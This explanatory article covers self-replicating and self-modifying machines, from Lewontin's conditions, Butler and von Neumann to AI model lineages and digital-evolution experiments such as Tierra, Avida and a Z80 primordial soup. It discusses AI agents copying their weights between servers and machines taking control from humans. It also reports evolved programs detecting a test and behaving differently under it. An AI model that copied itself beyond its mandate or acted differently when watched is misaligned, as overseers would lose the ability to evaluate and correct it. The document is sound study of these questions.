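# Self-modifying and self-replicating machines: inherited learning and evolutionary competition with humans

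## What it takes for machines to evolve

A self-replicating machine or computer program makes others like itself. A self-modifying machine changes its own program. Since the 1860s, writers have asked whether machines with both abilities would evolve as plants and animals have, without anyone planning the result, and whether they would then compete with people.

Suppose a program in a data centre can start a copy of itself on another computer, rewrite part of its own code and teach the copy whatever it has learned. Does natural selection apply to that program, and does the program become a rival of the people who built it? The first answer depends on what natural selection requires, which is surprisingly little.

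### The conditions for natural selection

The geneticist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary.

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in reproduction: some types survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment. The average number of viable offspring that a type leaves is its fitness.
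- Inheritance: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, so that the descendants of prolific parents tend to be prolific too.

The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. If the last one fails, so that offspring don't inherit their parents' fitness, selection can stall even though individuals still differ in fitness. This happens when the fittest individuals carry two different versions of a gene. The proportions of the two versions become stable, and the offspring of the fittest do no better than anyone else's.

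Lewontin's conditions require offspring to resemble their parents, but the resemblance can come from genes, culture or any other mechanism. The conditions also do not require scarcity. Lewontin gives the example of two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, then after three hours each founder of the fast strain has 512 descendants and each founder of the slow strain has 64. If the two strains began in equal numbers, the fast one now makes up eight-ninths of the population, although neither has taken anything from the other. Machines, like bacteria, could therefore evolve without competing for resources.

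Evolution does not require life either. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and those that copied faster took over the mixture. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the ordinary type every 4.1. At those rates, an equal mixture would hold about 1,400 mutants for each ordinary molecule after 41 minutes, if materials lasted. Without the chemical, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. Anything, living or not, that leaves copies of itself and whose features affect how many it leaves is called a replicator.

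### A bacterium, a computer virus and a family of AI models

A bacterium meets the conditions for evolution without help. It copies its DNA when it divides, and occasional errors alter the copy. Daughter cells inherit these errors, some of which change how fast the cells divide or whether they survive a drug.

A computer virus, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, is a harder case. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, compared the viruses of the late 1980s with a list of properties of living things and found most of them present. A virus stores a representation of itself, copies it to new machines and relies on its host's hardware and electricity much as a biological virus relies on its host's metabolism. But these viruses could not evolve on their own. A random change to a virus's code almost always breaks it, so copying errors produce hardly any working variants.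 Some viruses contained primitive routines for altering themselves, but otherwise new versions came from human programmers. The programs still formed a family tree with clear lines of descent. In Lewontin's terms, a virus has inheritance and differences in reproduction, and people supply the variation. If the programmers had stopped, the viruses that spread best would have become more common, but little new would have appeared.

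A current AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. During training, the network works through many examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller body of data, so the new model starts from the old one's weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student comes to behave like the teacher without receiving its weights. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and run in a loop. It takes a step, reads the result and chooses the next step until the task is done.

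A company might release a model, run many copies of it, fine-tune an improved version and retire the original. Copying the model is easy because its weights are a file from which any number of agents can run. Lo and Zhao (2026) mention in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

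Inheritance among models is also clear. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree in which the root is a model that nobody has fine-tuned, every other model has exactly one parent, and each child starts with its parent's weights. Many such trees exist on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced traits through the family trees of two million models there and found that members of a family show a significant resemblance. Those traits came from metadata and from descriptions posted with the models, so the resemblance does not establish Lewontin's third condition, which requires that the offspring of much-copied models are much copied themselves.

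Researchers disagree about whether AI has the variation that evolution requires. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), selection is routine in AI but heritable variation is not naturally present, because many models are monolithic and cannot generate variants of themselves. Selection without new variation only makes a population more uniform. Lo and Zhao disagree, arguing that model lineages (lines of descent that share weights, code or a training recipe) replicate through deployment and distillation, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention.

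Much of this disagreement depends on what one counts as the thing that evolves. A file of weights produces no variants, but the company that owns it constantly does, by training versions on different data and comparing the results. Lewontin's conditions do not specify the source of variation, so a model family meets them if people count as part of how it reproduces, as breeders do for dogs. This arrangement can be called breeder selection, because people decide which variants to copy. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that it will last for at least the first stage, with humans deciding which systems receive computing power and hence which lineages grow. The alternative is ecosystem selection, in which variants spread or vanish through open competition without anyone choosing among them. Some researchers have begun to build machines that carry out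 the reproductive cycle themselves. For instance, the small language model in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) copies itself with heritable variation.

Model families differ from bacteria in what they pass on. Under Darwinian inheritance, offspring receive only what the parent had at birth. Under Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, they also receive what the parent learned or acquired during its life. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses "Darwinian" for selection among existing AI models or agents and "Lamarckian" for learned improvements that later models or agents inherit. Fine-tuning is Lamarckian in this sense, since the child starts from its parent's final trained weights. However, companies usually keep a model's weights fixed while it serves customers, so what a running copy encounters in its work reaches the next version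 only if someone puts it into the training data.

### Where the idea came from

In 1860, within a year of *On the Origin of Species*, the American botanist Asa Gray compared species to boats to illustrate natural selection. Boat owners alter their boats, keep the best sorts and stop using the others, and Gray wrote that if boats could breed, they would doubtless pass on their variations. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, calls this perhaps the first published analogy of its kind.

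Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, wrote the first extended treatment three years later. His *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper dated 13 June 1863, argued that people were creating their own successors. He thought usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. He also identified vestigial organs, such as the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which he took to be the remnant of a broad, flat base that had once kept the heat off the table.

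Butler expected machines to gain supremacy but still treat people kindly, as people treat their horses and dogs, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Lo and Zhao have recently modelled this conjecture mathematically. Butler's version offers limited reassurance, because people also depend on sheep and slaughter them anyway, and his only reply was that machines cannot eat us. He also saw that the dependence would last only until "the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed", which he considered very remote, although he noticed that machinery was already helping to make machinery. He ended by urging people to destroy every machine.

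In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the objection that no machine reproduces by itself. He argued that flowers need bees and an ant colony leaves breeding to specialists, so a society of machines might reproduce collectively even if no single machine could. The same reply could also be made to the claim that an AI family cannot count as reproducing because it needs chips, power stations and engineers.

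In about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall combined learning and reproduction in an imaginary machine, which he described in a talk to a Cambridge discussion society, first published in 1994. The machine had wheels joined by belts. Whenever two wheels turned together, the belt between them tightened, so the machine came to associate events that occurred together. It might also make others like itself, with slight accidental variations, and the variants best at supplying themselves with fuel would stay active longest.

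The subject returned with the electronic computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) pointed out that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and cited *Erewhon*. In his argument, machines gain because they keep what they learn while every human has to start again, and reproduction plays no part.

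Wiener (1961), in *Cybernetics*, treated learning and reproduction as two forms of the same thing. An individual learns when experience changes it, and a species learns when its members vary, the variations are heritable and the harmful ones die out. Humans combine the two, since much of what human evolution has achieved is a capacity to learn within one lifetime. John von Neumann had already concluded that a machine could in principle be complicated enough to reproduce itself, and Wiener wanted a working procedure. He worked with electrical devices that turn one signal into another. His procedure feeds the same random noise to an unknown device and a set of standard components, then measures the average product of the unknown device's output and each component's output. These averages are the settings at which the components, added together, imitate the unknown device, and the whole process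 can run without human help. Wiener insisted that a true replica must be able to perform the same functions as the original. Distillation, which also copies behaviour from outputs, rests on a similar idea.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Good (1965) described how machines could improve by design. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the machine was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Vernor Vinge later reproduced the passage in *Technological Singularity*, along with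 Good's forecast that people would more likely than not build the machine within the twentieth century. The forecast failed, but the reasoning does not depend on the date. Good did assume, without showing it, that each machine could produce a better successor without running into some other limit.

Good's loop needs no population and no selection. Farmer, a physicist, and Belin, a lawyer, connected it to evolution in their 1991 essay comparing viruses with living things. They expected people to write the "genomes" of artificial organisms at first, for commercial purposes, much as engineers alter the blueprints of cars. Control could then pass to the products themselves, making them what the essay called "self-modifying, autonomous tools". They illustrated the change with a giraffe that decides longer necks would be good for its offspring and does the genetic engineering itself, instead of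 stretching its own neck.

Farmer and Belin predicted that machines would evolve extremely rapidly. They reasoned from human culture, which passes on acquired knowledge directly and took people to the moon within perhaps fifty thousand years. They gave two reasons for the speed. Offspring inherit what their parents acquired, and conscious design replaces random guessing. A machine lineage could have either without the other, but human culture has both, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. Farmer and Belin also thought that this evolution might lead to competition with humans.

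### Three questions often run together

Machines can evolve if they meet Lewontin's conditions. Model families already come close to doing so with human help, but it is unclear how much of the cycle machines can carry out alone. The ability to evolve does not imply hostility. Breeders have made dogs more useful to people, and the fast strain of bacteria in the broth did not harm the slow one.

Whether machines would evolve against human interests depends on which traits lead to more copies. Lo and Zhao call an AI system aligned if it uses some of its resources to serve people and self-directed if it uses all of them to replicate itself. Serving people leaves fewer resources for replication, so this trait spreads only if something makes up for the loss. Machines need not intend any of this, since systems whose behaviour leads to more copying become more common whatever their aims, if they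 have any.

Whether people would lose is a separate question, because a population of machines can retain some helpful behaviour but too little for humans to survive. Lo and Zhao therefore treat whether alignment appears, whether it persists and whether it is enough for human survival as three distinct problems. People could also lose to a machine that never evolved. Wiener had often heard that learning machines pose no new danger because people can turn them off. He replied that people can do so effectively only if they know when the danger point has come, and that building a machine does not guarantee that knowledge. His evidence was a checkers program that could learn to beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of operation.

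## How a machine can build a copy of itself

In a 1948 lecture, *The general and logical theory of automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann described a conflict between how machines build things and how organisms reproduce. A machine is usually more complicated than what it builds, as a car factory is more complicated than a car. To make a product, it seems to need a complete description of that product as well as equipment to read the description and carry it out. Each generation of machine-built machines should then be simpler than the last. But bacteria produce equally complicated bacteria, and over long stretches of evolution descendants have become more complicated than their ancestors. Von Neumann resolved the conflict with a design for a machine that reproduces.

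### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir of floating spare parts. About a dozen kinds of part would be enough, such as switches, girders, muscles, and tools for joining and cutting. The machine has three components and a tape, a chain of parts that encodes a description.

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts around it.
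- The copier, B, duplicates any tape without acting on what it encodes.
- The controller, C, sets A and B to work in turn.

The tape inside the machine describes A, B and C. Reproduction takes three steps.

1. C gives the tape to A, which builds a new A, B and C. This offspring has no tape yet, so it could not reproduce.
2. C gives the same tape to B, which makes a second tape.
3. C inserts the second tape into the offspring and releases it.

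The offspring is now identical to the parent. The machine has used its tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as text to copy, which avoids an infinite regress. A tape that described the whole machine, including the tape, would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain a description of that description, and so on. Von Neumann's tape describes only A, B and C, and B copies the tape for the offspring without needing a description of it.

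A machine could also copy itself without a tape, by inspecting its own body and reproducing what it finds. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) describes this as von Neumann's second solution and suggests that strands of RNA may have copied themselves this way before cells existed. Von Neumann preferred the tape because a machine can copy it from end to end. The parts of a body connect in all directions, so the machine would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already checked.

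In the lecture, von Neumann compared the tape to a gene and B's copying to the duplication of genetic material in a dividing cell. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA five years later. Cells use DNA in the same two ways as the machine uses its tape, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole strand without interpreting it. Von Neumann also noted that a real gene, unlike the tape, probably holds a few cues and not a complete description. Experimenters have since used a similar design for language models that make their own offspring.

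### Which changes pass to the offspring

The machine can also have a fourth component, D, that does some other job. If the tape describes D as well, the machine reproduces as before and every offspring has a D. If an accident alters one element, the effect depends on where that element is.

- In the tape's passage on D: A builds an altered component, D′, and B copies the altered passage. The offspring can still reproduce, and all its descendants have D′.
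- In the tape's passage on A: the parent still works, but it builds an offspring with a faulty constructor. That offspring is usually sterile, so the line ends with it. The same goes for B and C.
- In the body of A, B or C: the parent itself usually fails to make a complete copy.
- In the body of D, with the tape intact: the parent does its other job differently, but its offspring have the original D.

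The last case is a mechanical form of Darwinian inheritance. To pass on something it had learned, such a machine would need another component to write changes in its body back onto the tape.

The case of D′ makes evolution possible. If one version of D collects spare parts faster, the machines that carry it leave more offspring, and all three of Lewontin's conditions hold. This was von Neumann's main interest, according to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University. He thought self-copying alone was trivial, because growing crystals do it, and wanted to know what a machine needs to inherit variations.

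### The complexity threshold

*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* explains that von Neumann took the idea of a general-purpose constructor from Alan Turing. In 1936 Turing had shown that one fixed machine can carry out any computation that any other machine can, given suitable instructions. Von Neumann's constructor, A, is also fixed, and it builds a more complicated product by following a longer tape. If a machine consists only of A, B and C but its tape describes A, B, C and D, its offspring will be more complex than it is.

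Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, so a line of them degenerates, while machines above it can build equals or superiors, so complexity can grow from one generation to the next. In 1949 he guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of parts, if the parts were as simple as switches and girders, but he admitted that he had no good estimate. He also had no exact definition of complexity. His argument shows that a machine can have a more complex offspring, but it does not explain where a longer and better tape of instructions would come from. Either an engineer has to write it, or accidents and selection have to produce it.

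Von Neumann later moved the problem from a reservoir to a cellular automaton, at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. His automaton is an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. At every tick, a fixed rule determines each cell's new state from its own state and those of its four neighbours. The self-reproducing machine is a pattern of several thousand cells that reads a line of cells as its tape and builds the pattern the tape describes. Von Neumann left the design unfinished, and Arthur Burks, who edited his manuscript, showed how to complete it. Programmers eventually ran such a constructor, but *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* estimated that a computer of its day would need many weeks to produce a single copy.

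In 1984 Christopher Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build whatever its instructions describe, and found a far smaller pattern that copies itself. Langton's loop has 86 cells and copies itself in 151 ticks. Instructions circulate around the loop and flow out along an arm, which grows and turns left three times until it closes into a second loop. The same instructions then flow into the new loop, which uses them to copy itself. John Byl reduced the loop to 12 cells in 1989. Copying alone therefore takes very little complexity. But these loops build only more loops, whereas von Neumann's threshold concerns machines that can produce offspring more complex than themselves. Other self-copying programs have evolved inside computers.

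### A program that prints itself

The same double use works in ordinary software. This Python program prints its own text exactly:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores some text under the name s. The second line treats that text as a template, fills the gap marked %r with a quoted copy of s, and prints the result. (Python turns \n into a line break and %% into a single percent sign.) The stored text is the tape, which the program uses once as a template and once as plain text to insert.

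Programs that print their own text exist in every programming language that can express all possible computations. This follows from the recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. According to the theorem, for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). If f turns each program p into one that prints the text of p, then e prints its own text.

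To prove this, for any program x, let d(x) be the program that runs x on x's own text and then runs the program that x outputs. Let v be a program that, given x, outputs f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Then e runs v on v's own text, which outputs f(d(v)), or f(e), and then runs that output. So e does whatever f(e) does.

In the simplest case, f produces a program that prints p. It could also produce one that sends p to another computer, or one that changes a line of p and runs the new version. Programs that copy or rewrite themselves are therefore logically possible.

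### Copying software and copying hardware

A program that prints its own code does not reproduce the computer it runs on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file is so easy that self-reproduction can look trivial, whereas von Neumann asked how a machine could copy itself without help from anything else. When an AI agent copies its weights to another server, it copies only the equivalent of von Neumann's tape. The operating system does the work of the copier, B, and nothing has to do the work of the constructor, A, because somebody has already built the second server.

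Copying software is much faster than building hardware. A file of one terabyte crosses a link of 10 gigabits per second in about 13 minutes. Copies can multiply at that pace until they fill all the computers they can reach, but after that their number can grow only as fast as someone builds more computers.

### What a factory would have to make for itself

Engineers call the hardware problem one of closure, which means that a system can produce everything it needs to build itself. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) distinguish matter closure, where the system can make and assemble all its own parts; energy closure, where it can power the work; and information closure, where it can control the work. They consider computer viruses proof that artificial systems can reach full information closure. Matter closure is harder to reach. Ford's River Rouge complex near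 Detroit, begun in 1918, took in ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car, but it built cars, tractors and boats rather than copies of itself. Together, the factories of the United States do build more factories, but people run them.

If a factory cannot make one of its parts, its designer has to add a machine that can, and the new machine has parts of its own. NASA engineers and academics studied this problem in 1980, and *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) shows that the process ends only if making each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is r, a factory that starts with N parts needs N + rN + r²N + ... = N/(1 − r) parts in total. At r = 0.5 the factory doubles in size, and at r = 0.9 it grows tenfold.

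The study's design began with a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would extract its elements, and other sections would make parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. The factory would produce its own mass in a year. The team called its figures crude estimates, intended only to show that the idea was feasible.

They also found that the last few percent of the factory's materials would be much harder to obtain than the rest. In three estimates of what the factory would contain, it could obtain more than 90 percent of its materials by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. To obtain 100 percent, a factory made of only 18 chemical elements would need to process 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, and one made of 84 elements would need to process 2,984. The team thought it might be cheaper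 to produce 90 to 95 percent on site and ship in the rest, which they called "vitamin parts". Freitas and Merkle note that humans, similarly, can reproduce but cannot make their own vitamin C.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space, none of which involved self-copying, had estimated that closure of up to 96 percent was achievable. If the 100-ton factory reached that figure, each copy would need 4 of its 100 tons from outside. But each doubling of the population would need about twice the imports of the one before. Growing from one factory to 512 would take 511 copies and 2,044 tons of imports, and the next doubling would take another 2,048 tons. If the supplier could ship only 400 tons a year, the population would gain at most 100 factories a year, and its exponential growth would stop.

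The missing 4 percent would include the electronics, so measuring by weight also understates how much the factory depends on outside supplies. According to Freitas and Merkle, a chip-making machine of several tons may weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it. Chips are therefore easy to ship but very hard to make on site, and a factory cannot run without them.

### Physical copies so far

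Engineers and biologists have built systems that partly copy themselves. Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath started the RepRap project in 2005 to develop a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts. The first model made about half its parts by number, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, rods and electronics and assembled the machine. They also shared improved design files, so the printers evolved through changes that people made.

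In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Michael Levin and colleagues reported a system closer to von Neumann's reservoir. They took cells from frog embryos, which clump into small balls that swim by beating tiny hairs, and put the balls in a dish of loose cells. The balls swept these cells into piles, and the larger piles grew into new swimming balls that could do the same. The process usually died out within two generations. A computer search suggested a C-shaped parent, which gathered bigger piles and extended the process to as many as four generations. Its offspring grew into balls again, so they did not inherit the improvement. The loose cells, being alive, also did most of the building themselves. Von Neumann had warned that allowing whole organisms as parts defines the problem away.

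The Chinese company UBTECH opened a factory for humanoid robots in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026 and advertised it as "robots building robots". Its line is designed to finish a robot every ten minutes, and its planned capacity exceeds 10,000 a year. At that pace, 10,000 robots would take about 208 eight-hour shifts. Mixnews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) notes that these are design figures and that UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do. According to Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’*, the humanoids mostly stack, load and carry, while robot arms and other specialised equipment help with final assembly. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes as "Robots Making Robots" Takes Shape* (2026) reports that people work alongside them. UBTECH sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, while China produced about 635,000 industrial robots of all kinds in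 the first seven months.

UBTECH said in January 2026 that its Walker S2 humanoid was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to the think tank MERICS. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) reports that Hyundai will reach that output by 2028 but will train the robots to assemble components only by 2030, and for cars, not robots. The Liuzhou robots do not make their own chips or motors. UBTECH's vice president, Pang Jianxin, told Global Times that mass-producing the complex components at a reasonable cost would be extremely difficult without China's supply chain.

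## What self-copying programs have evolved in computers

Programs copy themselves far more easily than factories do, so researchers can watch them evolve. Since about 1990, experimenters have filled simulated computers with self-copying programs, introduced copying errors and let the programs compete for memory and processor time. A population in such a simulation can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions without anyone choosing which programs survive.

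### Tierra

Tierra, the best-known of these simulated worlds, is a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. The ecologist Thomas Ray built it and described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). He wrote one program of 80 instructions, the ancestor, that only copied itself. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, requested a free block of memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then received its own simulated processor and did the same. Tierra gave every program short turns of processor time. Once memory was about 80 percent full, it deleted programs, starting with the oldest and the most error-prone. It also flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so some copies differed from the original.

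Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions executed. Programs in Tierra marked their parts with short patterns and found each part by searching for its pattern. A single flipped bit could turn the pattern at the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the one that marked a program's end. The mutant then measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring that lacked the routine. Tierra prevented programs from writing in each other's memory but let them run each other's code, so the offspring copied themselves using a neighbour's routine. Where the rules favoured short programs, parasites outcompeted their hosts. But when hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, so the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

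Some 79-instruction hosts resisted these parasites, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. Programs called hyper-parasites captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code, used it to copy themselves, and drove the parasites extinct. Then came 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only beside others of their kind, followed by 27-instruction cheaters that exploited this cooperation. Ray had programmed none of these relationships. Parasites also preserved variety. When he switched off mutation and started a world with 20 sizes of host, 8 sizes survived after 30 million instructions, compared with 16, including the parasite, when he added a parasite to the same mixture.

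According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and could reproduce almost six times as fast as the ancestor. In a run where Ray shared out processor time in a way that favoured large programs, some grew to more than 23,000 instructions. The rule for sharing out processor time therefore largely determined whether programs shrank or grew.

### Avida

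Tierra's programs did no work beyond copying themselves and exploiting one another. Avida, a similar system, gives extra processor time to programs that solve problems. In their 2003 paper *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how random changes can produce a complicated ability. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that needed 15 instructions to copy itself and had 35 others that did nothing.

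In Avida, a program ran faster if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits. The simplest functions doubled its speed, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same digit and a 0 wherever they differ. Avida has only one built-in logic instruction, and a program must use it at least five times, in the right order, to perform EQU. The populations evolved for about 16,000 generations under three kinds of reward.

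| Functions that earned extra speed | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried more programs, an average of about 21.5 million different ones each, compared with 12.2 million in the populations rewarded for all nine functions. A program partway to EQU earned no reward, so selection did not preserve it. The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was essential, as long as enough of them were rewarded.

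Lenski and colleagues traced one successful family line through every mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change, in a program of 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed it. The final mutation changed only one instruction. The others were already in place, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler functions. The mutation just before it had removed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half, but when the team reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Selection can therefore build a complex function if the intermediate stages are useful for other reasons, and even a harmful mutation may contribute if its carriers survive long enough.

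Critics might say that the experimenters biased the experiment toward success by rewarding the intermediate steps. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. Their experiment supports that requirement, but it cannot establish how often such steps exist where nobody has chosen the rewards.

### Replicators from random code

Ray and Lenski's team both started with a hand-written replicator. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues started with random bytes. Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each, in a language where only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the combined program, which could overwrite itself, and split it back into two. It did not reward any behavior. In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over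 within 16,000 rounds.

Replicators had also emerged from random code in experiments in the 1990s, either because a starting program happened to copy itself or through mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that the replicators in their own experiments arose mostly because programs rewrote one another. Takeovers were about as common with mutation switched off, and only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within 128 rounds, which is long enough for a replicator present at the start to spread.

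Some of the same researchers have since revised this explanation. The 2024 experiments could detect a replicator only after it had taken over, but Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested each program directly. The first replicator appeared after about 5 million tests when programs rewrote one another, compared with 29 million when the team drew completely random programs. When the team made half of the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 tests. Rewriting is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, although random search beat it only when people chose a favourable mixture of bytes. Programs must still interact for replicators to spread, because a replicator copies itself onto other programs.

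The length of the shortest replicator also seems to affect whether replicators arise. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest replicator the 2024 team could write was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version it was 25. No replicators arose in either version after billions of program runs, although a replicator the team planted there often spread quickly.

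### Copying and problem-solving together

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) filled a grid with 524,288 random 32-byte programs written in the instructions of the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. Each of the grid's 32 niches had its own formula to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n. In each round, a program that gave correct answers on three test inputs was more likely to be joined to a partner and run, which was its only chance to copy itself. Correct answers alone did not copy a program, so it also needed working copying code. The experiment ran for a million rounds.

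1. Copying and problem-solving evolved together. Programs that could do both came to dominate many niches. A program that solved its problem but could not copy itself was soon overwritten.
2. The problems sped up the evolution of compact copying code. The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later replicators used a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory and needs only a few bytes. These took over even without problems to solve, because they survived mutation better, but problems made the change much faster.
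3. Charging for running time changed how programs behaved under test. When the team penalised slow solutions, programs evolved to stop as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to detect the test. One storage slot in the processor held the test input, which was rarely zero, and the same slot always held zero when programs met a partner. Some programs stopped early or skipped their copying code only when the slot was not zero.
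4. Hard problems required easier ones nearby. When 5 percent of partners came from anywhere on the grid, solutions to simple formulas spread into other niches and became the basis for harder ones. Completely separate niches solved nothing beyond formulas of the simplest kind, such as 2n + 1. Giving one problem the entire grid did not help much, since such runs solved at most 15 of the 32 problems.

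The fourth finding agrees with the Avida result, but here the team did not decide which problem should lead to which. They did choose the 32 problems, all of which were polynomials.

Cicala and colleagues ran a control experiment in which the system copied programs automatically, leaving all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. These programs solved the squared formulas in more than 96 percent of runs, compared with roughly 50 to 60 percent when programs had to copy themselves. For cubed formulas, the rates were 21 to 31 percent with automatic copying and 4 to 7 percent with self-copying. In this experiment, a breeder who wanted useful programs would therefore do better to copy them than to let them evolve their own copying.

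### Why digital evolution stalls

Life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for about four billion years. Tierra and Avida produce a rich variety at first but "ultimately peter out" (Standish, *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*). They lack open-ended evolution. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) informally defines this as evolution in which new, surprising and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear.

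Ray thought that Tierra had this property. To check, Standish estimated each program's complexity, meaning how many instructions' worth of information it contained, ignoring instructions that could change without affecting how the program behaved towards others. In a run of 6 billion instructions, program length grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526, but complexity did not rise. The ancestor had a complexity of about 70, while a 397-instruction program that appeared more than halfway through the run had a complexity of about 34, so most of its length added no information.

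In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed a more general test, which compares a system with a "neutral shadow". *Diversity Evolution* describes the shadow as a copy of the system in which the benefits of adaptation are shuffled at random. If a type becomes more common and lasts longer than expected from the shadow, its features probably explain its success. According to *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022), a system passes if new adaptive types keep appearing and either the number of types or their average accumulated success keeps growing. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that Tierra failed the test, while the fossil record since the appearance of multicellular life passed.

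Taylor's explanation is that Lewontin's three conditions are enough for evolution but not for endless novelty. He proposed five requirements:

- individuals robust enough to survive until they reproduce;
- a world that allows a practically unlimited variety of organisms and interactions;
- parents that can have offspring more complex than themselves;
- mutations that often lead from one workable design to another;
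- a continuing pressure to change, usually from other organisms that are also evolving.

Digital worlds tend to fall short on the second and the last. Tierra and Avida protect each program's memory from the others. Programs in an earlier system overwrote one another, so this protection made long runs possible, but it also limits how programs can interact. The environments are also simple, so a population soon exhausts what they offer. Ray's team tried to solve this by letting programs live across the internet, but complexity had still not grown by the time of Standish's paper.

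Most artificial evolutionary systems still reach a plateau, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025). Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by how much each image of it differs from all earlier ones, as judged by a neural network. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) criticizes such scores as impossible to interpret and offers an explicit formula instead. A simulation can keep changing its appearance without producing better-adapted organisms, so high visual novelty would not show that it had avoided a plateau.

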